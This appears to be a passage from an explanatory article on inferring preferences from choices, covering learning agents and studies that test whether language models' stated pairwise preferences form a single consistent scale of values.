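Early mistakes can reflect ignorance instead of values. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0 to an agent with a beta of 2. The agent doesn't know these values at first and chooses at random for 100 trials. It then learns them and picks the better option 88% of the time. An observer who pools all the choices will underestimate the difference between the options.

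| Trials observed | Share choosing the better option | Inferred difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 88% | 0.98 |

More data correct this error, unlike the one for the short-sighted agent, because this agent eventually stops making the mistake. Leaving out the first 100 trials would correct the error immediately, but the observer may not know when the agent stopped learning.

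*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves a general version of this result for a Boltzmann-rational agent whose value estimates approach the true values. The observer converts the overall frequency of each choice into a value, as in the table. If the agent learns fast enough, the observer's average error also approaches zero. The bound is weak for options that the agent rarely chooses, because the observer has little evidence about them.

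The paper also considers a no-regret learner, whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed choice. An observer can identify a nearly optimal action by copying the learner's latest one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's.

But the learner's other values may remain unknown. If it chooses the first option every time, it may value only that option or value all the options equally. Both explanations fit a no-regret learner, and further observation can't distinguish them if the learner never tries anything else.

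## Do language models choose from a single scale of values?

Most methods for inferring an agent's values start from its actions. An experimenter can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer and fit scores to its answers. These scores describe the model's stated choices, which may not come from one stable set of values and may have little to do with what the model does elsewhere.

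### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times in each order. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, prioritising outcomes that had appeared in few comparisons and pairs whose fitted values were close.

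They then fitted Thurstone's Gaussian model in a version that gives each outcome its own variance σ² as well as its own mean μ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Giving an outcome a large variance brings all its comparisons closer to 50–50. For 500 outcomes, this model has 998 free parameters, compared with 499 for a Bradley-Terry model.

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by held-out accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the fitted utilities predict the outcome that the model chose more often. Accuracy rose steadily with a model's capability, measured by its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. More capable models also made more decisive choices. The probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. The most capable models in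 the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

These results are good evidence of a consistent order, but they don't test the shape of the curve, and neither does the directional accuracy of the maze agents' scores. Many of the comparisons may also be easy, such as one between $10 and an asteroid impact, which a model can make without a refined scale of values.

Cycles may have fallen partly because the models became more decisive, since Mazeika and colleagues calculated the fall from sampled preferences. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. It fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but if one choice is sampled for each pair, the choices form a cycle in 11% of samples. If the agent becomes more decisive, it produces fewer cycles without becoming more coherent.

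### Favouring the first option

Language models often favour an option because of its position. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models.

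A constant bias towards the first option would produce the same pattern. Suppose the first position adds 2 to an option's log-odds, and the car is worth 0.5 more than the money. The model then picks the car 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. Averaging the two rates gives 55%, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, which corresponds to 62%, the rate without the bias. Averaging the rates keeps the direction of a preference but understates its strength.

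In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and standard deviations, and averaged the log-odds of the choices. For the seven open-weight models, they could read the choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them by asking repeatedly. Before a model produces a token, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token's probability follows the Boltzmann rule, with the logit as the value and beta equal to 1 divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Every language model that samples this way is therefore exactly Boltzmann-rational over its answer tokens within a single prompt, however erratic its preferences. The rule describes a model's preferences only if the logits in different prompts come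 from one fixed value for each portfolio.

When choosing between two portfolios, language models came close to using a single scale of values. All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In the open-weight models, a value function with two terms, the expected return and the average squared return, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the log-odds of their choices.

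Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between those two. The average values of Buchanan and Foster's stability index correspond to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would require a factor of 1. Llama 3.1 8B also had the weakest position bias, and Gemma 4 31B had one of the strongest. When both portfolios were identical, Llama 3.1 8B split its choices about 58–42, while Gemma 4 31B chose the same position almost every time.

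### A test for any single ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one score per item, combined with any fixed increasing curve, could explain a model's choices. They gave four tasks of 50 items each to seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the pedestrian that a runaway car should hit. Each of the 1,225 pairs in a task appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

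If the probability of choosing one item over another is a fixed increasing function of the difference in their values, choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 65% is a deficit of 15 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues ordered items by average win rate and averaged this deficit over all triples.

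Sampling error alone produces some deficit. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted an increasing curve that predicts how often one item is chosen over another from the gap between their average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve and compared the simulated deficits with the real one. This method uses gaps in average win rates to approximate gaps in scores, which is least reliable when the scores are widely spread.

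The test rejected a single ordering for nearly all 28 combinations of model and task. Different wordings might have elicited different preferences, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and presentation order. The deficit was still larger than chance would explain in every case, at the 5% level or better. The median excess ranged from a negligible 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on pedestrians.

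If each pair is always shown in the same order, position bias can produce intransitive choices even when the model's values are consistent. Suppose A, B and C are worth 0, 1.2 and 2.4, each pair is shown in alphabetical order, and appearing first adds 2 to an option's log-odds of being chosen. The model then chooses A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time, which is a cycle.

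A constant order bias can't explain the violations of strong transitivity in the pooled data, because each pair appeared equally often in both orders. Averaging the choice rates from the two orders gives another increasing function of the difference in value, so strong transitivity would still hold. But the pooled data mix four wordings, which could also cause violations. A test that used one wording and averaged over both orders would rule out both explanations.

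### Unequal noise or true cycles?

Chawla and colleagues present their result as evidence against fitting a single utility, the approach Mazeika and colleagues took. They say that model has identical noise for every item, but it gives each outcome its own variance. Unequal variances can break strong transitivity without creating a cycle, as in the earlier example with rates of 84%, 65% and 79%. The rejections are therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model and every other model with a fixed curve, but they don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues' model.

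A true cycle in a model's choices would refute the idea that it chooses from a single scale of values with independent Gaussian noise, since such noise can't produce a cycle, however unequal the variances are. Chawla and colleagues show one such cycle in GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

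They don't report how many cycles they found, and the average deficit combines cycles with milder violations. Even several cycles would be compatible with the earlier results, because fifty items form 19,600 triples and a cycle rate of 1% would allow 196 cycles. The two studies also used different models and different questions. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to fit both models to the same answers, compare their log loss on held-out pairs and count the cycles that chance can't explain.

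### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings and draws on one of them for each answer. Pooling the answers can then create a cycle, as pooling votes does in Condorcet's paradox. Their mixture model is

P(i over j) = sum of π(k)·[α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(u(i,k) − u(j,k))))] over all components k

Each component k has its own list of scores u and a weight π, the share of answers it produces. In a fraction α of those answers, the component picks at random. The fit allows up to five components, with a prior that favours fewer.

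The mixture was tested by holding out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time. It predicted these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases. It improved on the single scale most for pedestrians and half-lives, and little or not at all for cities and jokes.

Some components are easy to interpret. In human answers to the pedestrian task, the largest component (59%) corresponded to protecting children and pregnant women, and another (26%) to protecting doctors and executives. Others look like confusion about facts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components and 41st in the main one.

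A single component was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations. Gemma 3 12B needed only one for the three tasks other than pedestrians, but its answers on those tasks still violated strong transitivity by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points more than chance would explain. A single component follows an increasing curve even with random answers mixed in, so it can't produce these violations. Something other than a mixture of orderings must cause them, perhaps the position bias within a single order.

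DeepSeek-R1 14B shows the opposite problem on pedestrians, where the weights were equivalent to 4.9 equally large components. That is almost the maximum of five, and in simulations the method was less accurate at recovering five true components than at recovering fewer.

The fit also uses only the number of times each item won in each pair, so it can't show whether a model switches between orderings from one answer to the next. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same counts. They did not compare the mixture with multidimensional Elo or other models that can represent cycles without several orderings. The mixture's better predictions show that one scale is too simple for some tasks, but they are weaker evidence about what should replace it.

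### Five models and seven moral principles

One can rule out a mixture without fitting it. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90%, at least 80% of its orderings must put A above B and B above C. All of those put A above C, so the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, every mixture satisfies

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This holds for any number of orderings, and so for any number of components in the model of Chawla and colleagues.

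In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement and two others. They gave five models short descriptions of two wrongful acts and asked which was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model. The probabilities came from the first answer token, and all the models ran without reasoning.

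| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 | GPT-5.2, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 | 10 |
| One ordering, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 | 6 |
| Some mixture of orderings | 13 | 5 |

If the direction of each preference were random, only 0.24% of sets would have a consistent order. The 36 sets that had one are strong evidence that the preferences are structured, although 24 sets contained a cycle. A mixture of orderings fitted far fewer sets, so it is less plausible as a general explanation.

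However, the comparison penalizes decisive models. Probabilities of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99% easily satisfy weak transitivity but fail the mixture test, because 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 is 1.008, which is more than 1. The counts don't show how many sets failed by such small margins.

Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the list of violations in 26 of the 30 comparisons. Since Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, position bias may have created some of the cycles, as in the example with values of 0, 1.2 and 2.4.

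They also found that averaging can make a model look more consistent than it is. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture test. These four had similar average rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had not passed the mixture test in any individual set, and each of the other three had an average ranking that matched none of its individual rankings.

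This is a good reason not to pool different questions before testing for consistency, but a weaker reason not to average the two orders of the same question. The averages combined six groups of scenarios as well as the two orders, so they don't show which kind of pooling created the apparent consistency.

### Do high-utility outcomes make models work harder?

A model can have consistent stated preferences that don't affect its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Gaussian utilities to seven language models' choices in four areas: political policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with accuracies from 88.9% to 100%.

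They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

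| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome instead of low-utility | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling the models to make an effort raised their writing scores by about 208 Elo points, so they could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The upper end of the interval for the effect of high-utility outcomes was only 25 points. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either, and the result for essays was similar when the models could reason before writing.

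The last row shows that consequences can affect the quality of the models' writing, which was worse when success would fund something harmful. This is probably because their training had taught them to avoid helping such causes. Fitted utilities may also predict other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects on performance.

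### Why a good fit may not describe behaviour

Forced choices reveal only differences between outcomes, so they can't show whether a model would act to bring about the outcome it ranks higher. A model that cares strongly about both outcomes can give the same answers as one that cares about neither.

A consistent scale can come from knowledge instead of goals. On the city task, one component was enough for Gemma 4 31B, and its scores correlated strongly with the logarithm of population. This correlation doesn't imply that the model wants cities to be larger. Similarly, a model asked which state of the world it prefers may be reporting which one people generally consider better.

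The scale may also depend on the question format. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in several formats, to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various amounts of money. When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the ratings grew roughly as the amount raised to the power 0.2, so winning £10 rated only about 1.6 times as high as winning £1. When they rated all the amounts in one prompt, the ratings were nearly proportional to the money. The models also chose between gambles and sure amounts, and their ratings did not reliably explain these choices better than the sums of money did.

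Mazeika and colleagues did find some agreement between formats. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities can therefore predict answers outside the A-or-B format, but the model still only has to name a painting. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes had to walk to the objects they chose, so their scores summarised behaviour directly, though only in those mazes.
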